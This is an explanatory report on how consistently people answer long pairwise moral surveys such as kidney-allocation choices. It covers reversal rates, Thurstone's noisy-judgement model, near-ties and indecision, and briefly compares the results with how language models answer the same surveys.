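# Noise, Fatigue and Test-Retest Reliability in Long Pairwise Moral Surveys

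## What a long pairwise moral survey is and why its answers can disagree

In a pairwise moral survey, respondents choose which of two options is morally preferable, often for dozens or hundreds of pairs. Researchers use the answers to estimate how much weight people give to different moral considerations. But people who answer this many questions don't always answer consistently. Someone may choose one option from a pair on Monday and the other from the same pair on Thursday, or prefer A to B and B to C and then, a few items later, C to A.

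In one item from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people on an online research platform which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, could work 10 hours a week after the transplant and is of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight.

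The respondent has to choose which of two patients gets the kidney. Psychologists call this format forced choice, and it has no option for "neither" or "they have equal claims". Part of its appeal is that people find it easy. Choosing between two patients is a more natural task than saying, on a scale of 1 to 7, how much waiting time ought to count. Forced choice also gets around a familiar problem with rating scales, where some people rate everything near the top and others near the middle. A respondent who has to pick one patient can't rate both highly. *Item Response Modeling of Paired Comparison and Ranking Data* (Maydeu-Olivares and Brown, 2010) points out that comparisons can greatly reduce the effect of such uniform habits.

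Statisticians can also use the answers to model the person who gave them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers collect someone's choices, fit a mathematical model to them, and use it to simulate the choices that person would make in new cases. Teams have done this for driverless cars that must harm either passengers or pedestrians, for the delivery of donated food, and for kidney exchanges. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies preference elicitation to donor hearts.

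However, forced choice makes a respondent who thinks the two patients have equal claims pick one anyway, and they may pick the other next time. Their answers then look inconsistent, although Boerstler and colleagues note that their underlying decision strategy could be perfectly stable.

### Why the surveys grow long

A survey that compares every option with every other needs n(n − 1)/2 choices for n options. Each option is paired with n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice (A against B, then B against A), so the product is halved. Ten options need 45 choices and twenty need 190, so doubling the number of options roughly quadruples the number of choices.

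The US Forest Service's *The Method of Paired Comparisons* dates the pairing method back nearly 150 years, but the long moral survey goes back to 1927. That year, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, the Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. He asked 266 students to underline the more serious offence in each pair. If two offences seemed equally serious, they were to underline one anyway, "even if you have to make a sort of guess". No pair had more than five omissions.

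Thurstone wanted a scale that showed how far apart crimes were in seriousness. If 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B and only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B must lie further apart than B and C. To justify this, he imagined one judge going through the list repeatedly, with each offence seeming a little worse on some occasions and a little milder on others. His companion article, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also states the theory for a single observer who may not answer "equal". But his data came from 266 students who each went through the list once, and he used the differences between them in place of the fluctuations within one person. He called this a weak point in his argument. It is the one that matters most for this report, because such data can't show how often any one student would have changed an answer.

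When students compared homicide directly with rape, 56% called homicide worse, but the scale Thurstone built from all the comparisons put rape at the top. He remarked that this might be mere unreliability in the data. It might also be a real feature of how the students judged, but he couldn't check because each student made the comparisons only once. Group preferences can also be inconsistent even when every student is consistent. If one student ranks three crimes ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, then majorities put A over B, B over C, and C over A.

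Later researchers kept Thurstone's design but varied the number of pairs. Trynes (1993) had 78 New Zealand students and army personnel judge 10 crimes in all 45 pairs. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments* uses three questionnaires of 190 pairs each, on diverse subjects. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) short descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven moral principles such as loyalty or fairness. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The team wrote each pair at six levels of severity, making 126, and presented each of these in both orders.

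All of these are full designs, which pair every option with every other. The kidney surveys use only some of the possible pairs. In the simpler of the two surveys that Boerstler and colleagues ran, patients differed on four features with three possible values each. That allows 81 different patients and 3,240 different pairs, far more than anyone will answer. So the researchers used 60 items in each session: 52 pairs drawn at random, six fixed pairs repeated in every session, and two items to catch people who weren't reading.

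Random pairs are good for estimating how much each feature counts, and the estimates extend to patients the respondent never saw. But they are poor for finding circular preferences, because that requires a triad: three options and all three choices between them. A full design with 10 options contains 120 triads. With 52 pairs drawn evenly from 3,240, a complete triad will appear about once every three sessions, by a rough count. Researchers who use random pairs therefore tend to assume that preferences aren't circular, and seldom test it. The standard model gives each patient a score and predicts that the higher score will usually win, which rules out circular preferences. Boerstler and colleagues list the absence of circular preferences among the assumptions of the model they fitted. If a respondent did have them, the model would treat part of them as error.

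### One circle, two explanations

Suppose patient A would gain 10 years of life and has waited seven years, patient B would gain 15 and has waited five, and patient C would gain 20 and has waited three.

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The three pairwise choices among A, B and C can come out in eight ways. Six fit a ranking of the three patients, and *Measurements of Rationality* lists those six. The other two are circles, either A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. Three options whose choices form a circle are called a cyclic triad.

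A reversal occurs when someone picks A over B on one occasion and B over A on another. Detecting one requires showing the person the same pair twice, whereas three pairs shown once each are enough to detect a cyclic triad. A person can produce either without the other.

Wasson and colleagues hold that variable answers are not irrational in themselves. Circular answers are harder to excuse if the person stands by them. Wasson and colleagues give the example of an AI system that must choose among three military targets. Striking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking the second would damage an ally's tanks, and striking the third would destroy a religious site. If the system judges the first strike worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, then no set of numbers can express how wrong each strike is, and the system was not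 avoiding the greater wrong.

That argument holds only if the circle is real, and a researcher can't tell whether it is from a single pass through a survey. For example, two respondents, Ruth and Omar, might both see the three kidney patients.

Ruth gives the kidney to whichever patient would gain more years of life, unless the gap is five years or less, when she goes by waiting time. Patient B would gain five more years than patient A, but A has waited longer, so she picks A. Patient C would gain five more years than B, but B has waited longer, so she picks B. C would gain ten more years than A, so she picks C. She has applied her rule correctly each time and would give the same three answers tomorrow.

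Omar goes by waiting time alone, so he ranks A first, B next and C last. He picks A over B and B over C, but when he compares A with C, he misreads a line and picks C.

Ruth and Omar gave identical answers, so the researcher cannot tell from them that Ruth has a settled circular preference and Omar made a slip. The researcher also cannot tell which answer was the slip, because changing any one of the three would break the circle and produce a consistent ranking. A slip can also go undetected. If Omar had misread the comparison of A with B instead, his answers would have implied the ranking B, A, C, and he would have passed the transitivity test despite the wrong answer.

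Some philosophers think that people like Ruth are common. *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, discusses a book by Larry Temkin, who argues that moral intuitions are often intransitive and that we must give up either transitivity or some strong intuitions. The post also describes moral judgement as very noisy, which limits how much fine moral detail anyone can discern. If that is right, many people who seem to be like Ruth are actually like Omar. Preferences can also be truly circular for a more ordinary reason. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes people whose motives differ from one comparison to the next, so that they have a reason for each choice but the reasons don't produce a consistent ranking.

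The obvious remedy is to repeat the question. If Ruth and Omar each choose between A and C ten times, Ruth will pick C every time, while Omar, if he slips once in ten, will pick A about nine times. Repetition also changes what counts as a preference. *CurmElo*, a paper on forced-choice ranking, follows the convention that a person prefers one option to another if they choose it at least half the time, so the less preferred option can sometimes win. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with injuries to part of the frontal lobes, used repetition extensively. Participants chose among five items in each of three categories, including art and gambles, and made each of the ten pairwise choices in a category 15 times. This let the researchers distinguish people whose choices wavered from people whose preferences were circular,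 and they found that the patients' choices wavered but were not circular.

Even so, repeated items only begin to settle the matter. If Omar picks C by mistake one time in ten, he will pick it twice running about one time in a hundred, so two presentations are quite informative. But if A and C are nearly tied for him and he picks C four times in ten, he will pick it twice running about one time in six, and we learn little from two presentations. These figures assume that each answer is independent of the others, as Slater (1961) did in his statistical analysis of such surveys. In practice people may recognise a pair and repeat their earlier answer, which makes them look steadier than they are. Boerstler and colleagues tried to prevent this by swapping the patients left and right and shuffling the order of the features. People also sometimes change their minds for good reasons between one occasion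 and the next, and shuffling does not address that.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is a person's tendency to give the same answer again. Test-retest reliability is how closely the answers people give at one time, or scores built from those answers, agree with those from the same people at another time. Validity, in these surveys, is whether an answer reflects the view the person would hold after thinking it over. A reliable and valid answer can still be morally wrong. Thurstone measured how serious the students judged each offence to be, and he allowed that they might be quite wrong.

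A person's answers can be reliable without being valid. Someone who reads only the first feature on the screen may give the same answer to the same pair for weeks. The survey format can also shift answers in a repeatable way. *Moral preference reversals*, which covers six studies with 719 participants in total, compares judgements of directly killing a person to save many others with judgements of indirectly killing a person to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated the acts separately, but the difference reversed when they evaluated them side by side. A respondent could give either answer every time within its own format, so high reliability in a pairwise survey would not show that a different way of asking produces the opposite verdict.

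People's answers can also change for good reasons. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about who should receive a kidney, and 4 changed their opinions during the interview. The researchers took this as a sign that people were learning as they went. The later answers of these 4 may well be closer to their considered views. If so, a researcher who scored the changes as error would discard the better answers. Six of the 20 expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements, which a forced-choice survey would have missed because it records only A or B.

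When two of a person's answers disagree, the cause may be a slip, an arbitrary choice between options the person values equally, a change of mind, or moral preferences that are truly circular. Noise is the part of this variation that doesn't come from a change in the options or in the person's moral view. How much of the disagreement within one person's answers is noise?

The question has become more pressing since researchers began giving language models the same kind of survey. Wasson and colleagues can read a model's probability of choosing each option from a single trial, whereas a researcher has to estimate a person's from repeated answers. They set no human benchmark, on the grounds that one can ask whether a system's choices have any order without reference to people. That is reasonable for their purpose, but anyone who wants to call a model less consistent than a person needs the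 human figure. The raw count of circles in people's answers isn't enough, because an unknown share of them come from respondents like Omar.

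## How often people reverse the same moral choice

A researcher can only tell Ruth from Omar by asking the same question again. Boerstler and colleagues point out that researchers who use moral surveys to design AI systems almost never do this. Their own kidney surveys did, and most of what we know about reversals in long pairwise moral surveys comes from those surveys and a larger follow-up.

### Six kidney choices, asked up to twenty times

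Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies, each with up to ten 60-item sessions over two weeks. The four features in Study One were decades of life gained, number of children, drinks per day before diagnosis and serious crimes committed. Study Two used the five features from the example that opened the previous section.

The researchers designed three of the six repeated pairs to be easy and three to split opinion. Each session included all six pairs once in Study One and twice in Study Two, so someone who finished all ten sessions in Study Two answered each pair 20 times.

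The researchers measured response stability, the share of a person's choices between the same two patients that went to the one they chose more often. They identified patients by their features, regardless of position on the screen. Someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 was 80% stable. The lowest possible value is 50%, because one of the two patients always gets at least half the choices.

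Of the 30 people recruited for Study One, 17 answered all 600 items, and the analysis covers the 19 who answered at least 300. Of the 82 recruited for Study Two, 29 answered everything and 52 answered enough to be included. The team also excluded any session with a failed attention check. So the results describe fairly persistent and attentive people, and those who dropped out may well have been less consistent.

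In Study Two, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the three easy pairs, and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the three controversial ones. The pair quoted in the previous section had the lowest average, 85.8%.

People differed widely around these averages. On that same pair, Boerstler and colleagues count 20 people who chose the same patient every time and 4 who did so less than 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice. (The counts in their appendix add up to 55 people instead of 52, so the shares are approximate.) Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs, but many of the others wavered on only some of them.

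Answers were more stable in Study One, partly because two of its three "controversial" pairs turned out not to be controversial. About 92% of answers to each of those two pairs favored the same patient, and stability was 95.3% on one and 93.9% on the other. The third pair divided people 59% to 41%, and its stability was 89.7%.

The paper gives inconsistent ranges for instability on controversial pairs. The range is "around 10-18%" in the abstract of both the published and extended versions, but 10–15% in the discussion section. Subtracting the tabulated stability figures from 100% gives 10.3%, 12.1%, 13.6% and 14.2% for the four pairs that were actually controversial. No pair in either study reaches 18%, so 10–14% is the range to use.

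### From stability to reversal rate

An instability of 14% means that 14% of people's answers differ from the answer they choose most often for that pair. The reversal rate, which is the probability that two of a person's answers to the same pair differ, is usually higher, so people typically change their answer more than 14% of the time.

Suppose someone sees a pair 20 times and picks patient A 17 times and patient B 3 times. They are 85% stable. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible combinations of two answers, and 17 × 3 = 51 of them contain one A and one B. So two of this person's answers, chosen at random, have a 27% chance of disagreeing.

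In general, if a person answers n times with stability s, then

reversal rate = 2s(1 − s) × n/(n − 1).

The 2 is there because the favourite answer can come first or second. The last factor corrects for never comparing an answer with itself.

The average reversal rate for a whole sample depends on the spread of people's stability as well as its mean, because people who never waver contribute nothing and people near 50% contribute a lot. The average of s(1 − s) equals m(1 − m) − SD², where m is the mean stability and SD its standard deviation. For Study Two's first controversial pair, m is 0.858 and the SD is 0.141, which gives 0.122 − 0.020 = 0.102. Doubling this and multiplying by 20/19 gives a reversal rate of about 21%.

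The table applies the same calculation to the other pairs, assuming 10 answers per person in Study One and 20 in Study Two.

| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Mean stability (SD) | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs, both studies | 99.0–99.7% | 98.9–99.6% (1.7–3.8) | 1–2% |
| Study One, meant to be controversial (1) | 92.0% | 95.3% (12.3) | 7% |
| Study One, meant to be controversial (2) | 92.1% | 93.9% (13.4) | 9% |
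| Study One, meant to be controversial (3) | 59.0% | 89.7% (15.1) | 15% |
| Study Two, controversial (1) | 63.2% | 85.8% (14.1) | 21% |
| Study Two, controversial (2) | 52.9% | 86.4% (14.4) | 20% |
| Study Two, controversial (3) | 71.9% | 87.9% (14.5) | 18% |

Not everyone finished every session, so Study Two's analysis includes 5,544 answers to the repeated pairs, or about 18 per person per pair instead of 20. Using 18 raises the 21% by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

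Another advantage of the reversal rate is that, unlike stability, it doesn't depend on how many times the researcher asked. Someone who tosses a fair coin for every answer should reverse half the time, however often we ask. But their measured stability will be about 59% after 20 askings, 66% after six and 75% after two, because in a short run one side usually gets ahead by luck. So a stability of 80% is less impressive in a study that asked each pair six times than in one that asked it 20 times.

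On Study Two's controversial pairs, people reversed their own answers about 20% of the time, much less often than two different people would disagree. On the second pair, 52.9% of answers favoured one patient and 47.1% the other, so two answers from different people would disagree about 50% of the time, while two answers from the same person disagree about 20% of the time. For the other two pairs, the figures are roughly 47% against 21% and 40% against 18%. Most of the division in the sample therefore comes from people with different views, since the two rates would be close together if it came mainly from individuals who couldn't make up their minds.

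Boerstler and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a different method. To use all 60 answers in each session, including those to pairs that appeared only once, they trained a statistical model on each session separately and had it predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, two models trained on different sessions from the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. The team was surprised that the difference was so small.

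I think this comparison makes people look worse than they are.

Each same-person model was trained on only one session, while the models of different people were trained on all of a person's sessions, up to ten. Models trained on more data make fewer errors, which favors the between-person figure. As a control, the team invented a respondent who follows a strict rule with perfect consistency (the kidney goes to whoever has waited longer, then to whoever has more elderly dependents, and so on) and trained models on that respondent's answers in the same way. Those models agreed with each other only 88.6% of the time. So about 11 of the 20 points of disagreement between a real person's sessions would have appeared even if the person had been perfectly consistent. The remaining 9 points are a rough guess at people's own inconsistency, since a strict rule may be easier for the models to learn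 than the way people actually decide.

### A larger sample and harder choices

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with many more people. They described each patient by eight features, with additions such as the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Each session again had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes on average. The next session followed about 45 hours later.

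Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 of them who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, including 132 who completed all five. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, so each person in the analysis answered each of these pairs six to ten times.

The researchers varied how much the features conflicted. In two of the six pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the pairs and was higher on the four with more conflict.

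An exact conversion to reversal rates requires knowing how much stability varied between people on each pair, but the average alone gives upper and lower limits. If the average instability is d, the reversal rate is highest, at 2d(1 − d), when everyone is equally unstable. It is lowest, at d, when some people choose each option exactly half the time and everyone else always chooses the same one. Both limits are then multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n averaged about eight. The reversal rate was therefore between 7% and 13% for the steadiest pair and between 23% and 37% for the least steady. If people's stability varied about as much as it did on Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, the rate for the least steady pair would be around 32%.

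These rates are clearly higher than in the earlier study, even for the easy pairs. Differences between the pairs may explain part of this. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs, one option's only advantage was ten hours of work a week, while the other option had 15 extra years of life and three other advantages. In one of the pairs that Keswani and colleagues used, the only advantage on one side was five extra years of life, so a respondent who cares mostly about years gained has a real decision to make. The respondents may also have differed. Boerstler and colleagues only accepted experienced survey takers with approval ratings of at least 98%, while the larger study recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

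Neither study measures the reversal rate for a typical pair. Keswani and colleagues chose their six pairs from 17 candidates after a pilot with 67 people, partly because those six covered a wide range of agreement. A survey that draws patients at random will have a different mix of easy and hard choices, and so a different average reversal rate.

It would also be useful to know how often people reverse within a session and how often they do so between sessions. Someone who gives the kidney to A and then to B twenty minutes later has probably not rethought their ethics, but over several days they might have. Study Two and the larger survey both showed each pair twice per session, so both rates could be calculated from either dataset, but neither paper reports them separately. Keswani and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone could do the calculation.

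One study fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that a person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). This weakly suggests that some reversals build up over days. The correlation would probably look weak in any case, though, because a model fitted to 60 answers about patients with eight features is quite noisy.

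### Sacrificial dilemmas, a week apart

The kidney studies all come from overlapping teams and concern a single kind of decision. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can cause one person's death to save five others. Participants judged the same six dilemmas in three waves, 6 to 8 days apart. The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two waves to make the stories harder to recognise.

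People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle, so they were not forced to choose a side. The scale lets us distinguish small adjustments from changes of verdict.

Among the 288 people with usable answers in the first two waves, an average of 49% of ratings changed between waves, typically by about two points. In all, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched between saying the agent should act and saying the agent shouldn't. This share ranged from 8% in the transplant dilemma to 20% in "Gas". The correlation between the two waves averaged .66. Between the second and third waves, with 241 people, 43% of ratings changed, 12% crossed the midpoint, and the correlation was .74.

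The 14% reversal rate looks lower than the rates for controversial kidney pairs partly because people could answer "neither". Another 11% of ratings moved to or from the midpoint. If the survey had forced a choice, and people had chosen at random whenever they felt neutral, about half of these ratings would have reversed, bringing the rate to roughly 20%. People who chose the midpoint both times would add a little more.

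These changes were spread across many people rather than concentrated in a small, erratic group. Of the 288 people, 54% changed their verdict on at least one of the six dilemmas, but only about 5% did so on three or more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of changing on each dilemma, we would expect about 60% to change at least once. The results are therefore fairly close to what we would see if nearly everyone were somewhat unreliable.

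### Why scores are steadier than answers

Psychologists often report much higher reliability than these reversals would suggest. This is because they usually correlate scores that combine many answers, and such a score can be stable even when individual answers change.

Think of each answer as part stable tendency and part random error. When we add up k answers, the stable tendency pushes the total in the same direction every time, so its variance grows with k². The errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only with k. If single answers have a test-retest correlation of r, the total then has a correlation of

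kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = .15, a single answer is a very weak predictor of what the person will say a month later. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of .64 for the total of ten such answers and .81 for the total of 24.

Luke and Gawronski studied moral dilemmas with the CNI model, which turns a person's answers to many dilemmas into three scores. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, describes the scores as sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general tendency towards inaction. It reports that the original set had 24 dilemmas and a later one has 48. When Luke and Gawronski compared scores taken one month apart, two of them correlated at .81 and .84 and the third at .41. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 24 dilemmas can produce a correlation of .81 even if single answers correlate at only .15. This is only an illustration, because CNI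 scores come from a statistical model and aren't simple totals, but it shows that a correlation above .80 is compatible with many reversals.

The .41 is also a reason for caution, because the formula assumes that all the answers reflect the same stable tendency. If each dilemma instead brings out a separate reaction, adding more dilemmas helps much less.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's correlation of .66 is hard to compare with the same figure from an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, although they treat the match as a replication. Their .66 is an average of correlations for single dilemmas, while Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average answer across five dilemmas, which should be more stable than single answers. If the five dilemmas all measured one tendency, single answers in the earlier study would have had a correlation of only about .28. Some of the difference between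 .28 and .66 may come from the earlier study's yes-or-no format, which records less information than a seven-point scale.

The same caution applies to the finding that dilemmas are about as stable as other moral measures, whose test-retest correlations run from .44 to .82, because many of those correlations are for whole questionnaires. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) makes a fairer comparison, between judgements of dilemmas and of individual statements in two moral questionnaires. It finds similar stability for the dilemmas and the statements on three measures, so there is little reason to think that dilemmas are unusually unstable.

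In pairwise surveys, the weight that researchers estimate for each feature also combines many answers, as a total score does. A person can reverse a fifth of their hard choices and still show, over 60 items, that they care more about years gained than about working hours. But researchers use the same 60 choices to estimate weights for five or eight features, so each weight is based on much less evidence than a single score built from 60 answers would be.

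## Error, near-ties and changes of mind

People reversed about one in five of their answers to the controversial kidney pairs. A reversal can have at least four causes, and each should produce a different pattern of answers when a researcher asks about the same pair ten times.

A slip is an answer that goes against a clear preference. For example, Omar, who decides by waiting time alone, might misread a line and give the kidney to the patient who has waited less. If he is asked the same question ten times, nine or ten of his answers should favour the same patient, and a slip could fall anywhere in the sequence. He would correct it if someone pointed it out.

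A near-tie is a pair whose two options the person values almost equally. Suppose Grace cares about both years gained and waiting time. Patient A would gain 25 years and has waited five, while patient B would gain 20 and has waited seven. She weighs them slightly differently each time, so if she saw the pair ten times, her answers might split six to four in no particular order. If A stood to gain 40 years, she would pick A almost every time.

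Some people may not rank the two patients. Daniel thinks that years of life and waiting time both matter, but he has no view on how much of one makes up for less of the other. His answers may also split six to four. To distinguish this from an exact tie, philosophers improve one option slightly. Any improvement should break a tie, so if Daniel is just as torn when A would gain 26 years, the patients weren't tied. The test is harder to apply to Grace, because one extra year won't change her answers much either if her judgement is noisy. A researcher would have to raise the years in steps and see how quickly the answers settle. Stable answers don't prove that a person ranks the options, because Daniel may adopt an arbitrary rule, such as going by years gained whenever he is stuck, and then give the same answer ten times.

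The remaining possibility is that Nadia really changes her mind. At first she ignores how many hours each patient could work, but she then decides that working hours indicate quality of life after the transplant. She picks A five times and then B five times, and her answers to other pairs shift in the same direction.

Neither response stability nor the reversal rate depends on the order of the answers, so Nadia gets the same scores as someone who tosses a coin and happens to split five to five. But only two of the 252 ways to arrange five As and five Bs contain a single switch, so a coin-tosser with that split would produce one of them less than 1% of the time.

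### Thurstone's model of a noisy judgement

In Thurstone's model, each patient has a fixed average value for the respondent, a for patient A and b for patient B. Each time the respondent compares the two, the value they perceive for each patient is a random draw around that patient's average, and they pick the patient with the higher draw. The draws follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ, is the model's scale, so a larger scale means noisier choices.

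The choice depends on the gap between the two draws, which averages a − b. If the draws are independent, their variances add up to 2σ², so the gap has a standard deviation of √2σ. The respondent picks A whenever the gap is above zero, so

P(choose A) = Φ((a − b) / (√2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose Grace's scale is 4 points, and she values patient A at 21 points and patient B at 20. Then z is 1/5.66, or 0.18, and she picks A 57% of the time. If she judges this pair twice, her answers will disagree 49% of the time, nearly as often as two coin tosses. If another pair has values of 25 and 10, z is 2.65, she picks the better patient 99.6% of the time, and her reversal rate is under 1%, even though she is equally careful with both pairs. A reversal rate of 20% corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 times the scale.

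The choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the gap to the scale. Doubling both leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone can't distinguish strong preferences with a lot of noise from mild preferences with little noise.

Under a constant slip rate, people always know which patient they prefer but give the wrong answer with a fixed probability e. Two answers to the same pair disagree when exactly one of them is a slip, so the reversal rate is 2e(1 − e) for every pair, easy or hard. To produce 20% reversals on the controversial pairs, e would have to be about 11%, but then people would also reverse 20% of their answers to the easy pairs, and they reversed only 1–2% of those. A constant slip rate can therefore be no higher than about 1%, which on its own would produce only about 2% reversals on the controversial pairs.

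However, this argument doesn't rule out misreading. A respondent could misread a line in the easy pair, where one patient had 15 extra years of life and three other advantages, and still choose the same patient, but the same mistake could change the answer on a close pair. People who misread lines equally often on every pair would therefore reverse more often on close pairs, and in Thurstone's model their misreading would be part of σ.

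Pressing the wrong button is easier to rule out. In Study Two, Boerstler and colleagues followed each choice with a screen that showed which patient, A or B, would get the kidney and offered a chance to go back. People went back in fewer than 2% of trials for every repeated pair, including the controversial ones. The screen would have alerted someone who had clicked on the wrong patient, but not someone who had misread a patient's features.

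### Reversals and close priorities

If near-ties cause most reversals, respondents should reverse their choices most often on pairs that are close for them. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each respondent's choices. The model resembles Thurstone's but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. It assigns a weight to each feature and sums a patient's weighted features into a priority score. The difference between two patients' scores estimates how clear the choice was for the respondent.

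On the three controversial pairs in Study Two, people were more stable when this difference in scores was larger. The Pearson correlation was .43, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, was .54. A constant slip rate would produce no correlation. The difference in scores accounts for about 18% of the variation in stability (.43 squared), but this probably understates the true relationship, because the researchers estimated both quantities from a limited number of answers.

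One of the easy pairs also differed on all five features, and its stability was 99.0%, so the close pairs weren't simply the ones with more to read.

The analysis overstates the correlation because the team fitted the weights to all of a person's choices, including their answers to the repeated pairs. An even split on a repeated pair pulls the two patients' estimated scores together, so the fitting method itself produces some of the correlation. In their larger survey, Keswani and colleagues avoided this by fitting the weights only to the other pairs. They still found, for all six repeated pairs, that people's answers were less stable when the scores were closer.

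Their method has a different weakness. A Bradley-Terry model can only measure gaps relative to noise, so it gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently. These people therefore tend to have both larger score differences and higher stability. Boerstler and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but the larger survey's formula uses the weights unscaled. Each problem affects only one of the studies, and both studies link unstable answers to near-ties.

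### When people may decline to choose

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) set out to measure the indecision that forced choice hides. They asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also ask for a coin flip.

| Answer | Coin flip allowed (62 people) | Forced choice (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
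| More popular patient | 581 (62%) | 751 (83%) |
| Less popular patient | 74 (8%) | 149 (17%) |
| Flip a coin | 275 (30%) | – |

If undecided people choose at random when forced, the 275 coin flips should split evenly between the two patients, and the less popular patient would get 23% of all answers. If they instead divide in the same way as people who did choose, that patient would get 11%. The actual figure was 17%, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both hypotheses. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the undecided answers must have gone to the more popular patient.

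The study shows that undecided people's forced answers, taken together, are not pure coin tosses. The team also concludes that people are sometimes undecided even when the options are not nearly equal, which may also be true, but this result doesn't establish it. If people ask for a coin toss whenever they perceive a small gap, those small gaps will still favour the better patient more often than not, and so will the forced answers. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as draws from a single Thurstone distribution predicts that 19% will favour the less popular patient under forced choice, close to the 17% observed.

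People may want a coin flip for other reasons. McElfresh and colleagues list cases where both options are bad, both are attractive, or each is better in some respects. They also cite research finding that people do not want to "play god" and would like someone or something else to take responsibility. Such a person might have a preference and give the same answer every time if pressed.

In the team's models of forced choice, an undecided person sometimes draws again from their preferences until they get a definite answer, and sometimes picks at random. Random picking alone could produce reversals on the scale seen in the kidney surveys. For example, someone who wants a coin flip 30% of the time and otherwise always prefers A will choose B 15% of the time if they pick at random when undecided, which gives a reversal rate of about 26%.

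Some people resolve their indecision with a rule instead. Keswani and colleagues gave 20 interviewees two pairs on which participants in the earlier kidney surveys had often changed their answers. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other. One thought the pros and cons seemed to "cancel each other out" and chose by waiting time. Another described being "in a spot of indecisiveness" and chose by years gained. If they use the same rule next time, their answers will look stable even though they felt undecided.

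Other interviewees wanted more information, and the researchers note that people may make different assumptions about missing details on different occasions. For example, two interviewees thought dependents mattered only if they or the patient were young, but the descriptions gave no ages. Someone who pictures toddlers in one session and teenagers in the next could reverse their answer without being indifferent or changing their moral view.

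*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave similar kidney choices to language models released in 2024 and 2025, and found that they seldom expressed indecision by choosing options such as flipping a coin. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but they still didn't match the human pattern.

On 14 forced choices, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time, depending on the model. The human figure measures how much people disagree with each other, so it isn't comparable to the models' figures, which measure how much each model's answers varied over 60 runs. Dickerson and colleagues nevertheless present the gap as a contrast between human variability and machine determinism. A comparable human figure would require asking one person the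 same questions repeatedly.

### Looking for changed minds

In the larger kidney survey, Keswani and colleagues tried to identify people whose way of deciding had changed. They fitted a model to each of a person's sessions and measured how often models from successive sessions made the same prediction on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance agreement. They then split the 404 people into four groups, by whether their answers were above or below the median in stability and whether their fitted models were.

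| Group | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | Narrowed in the same way, but used more features to begin with |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Used the most features, and the importance of each shifted |

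If the two kinds of stability were unrelated, each group would contain about 101 people. The concentration in two groups could mean that people who change how they decide also reverse their answers more often. Noise could also produce it, because noisy answers lower response stability and make each session's fitted model less accurate.

The evidence for shifting priorities in the group of 153 is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a correlation of .74 between session number and the amount of shift, but their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall. The total would rise even for someone whose priorities never changed but whose answers were noisy, because the fitted weights would differ a little each time. This group's total could be larger than the others' simply because its answers were noisier.

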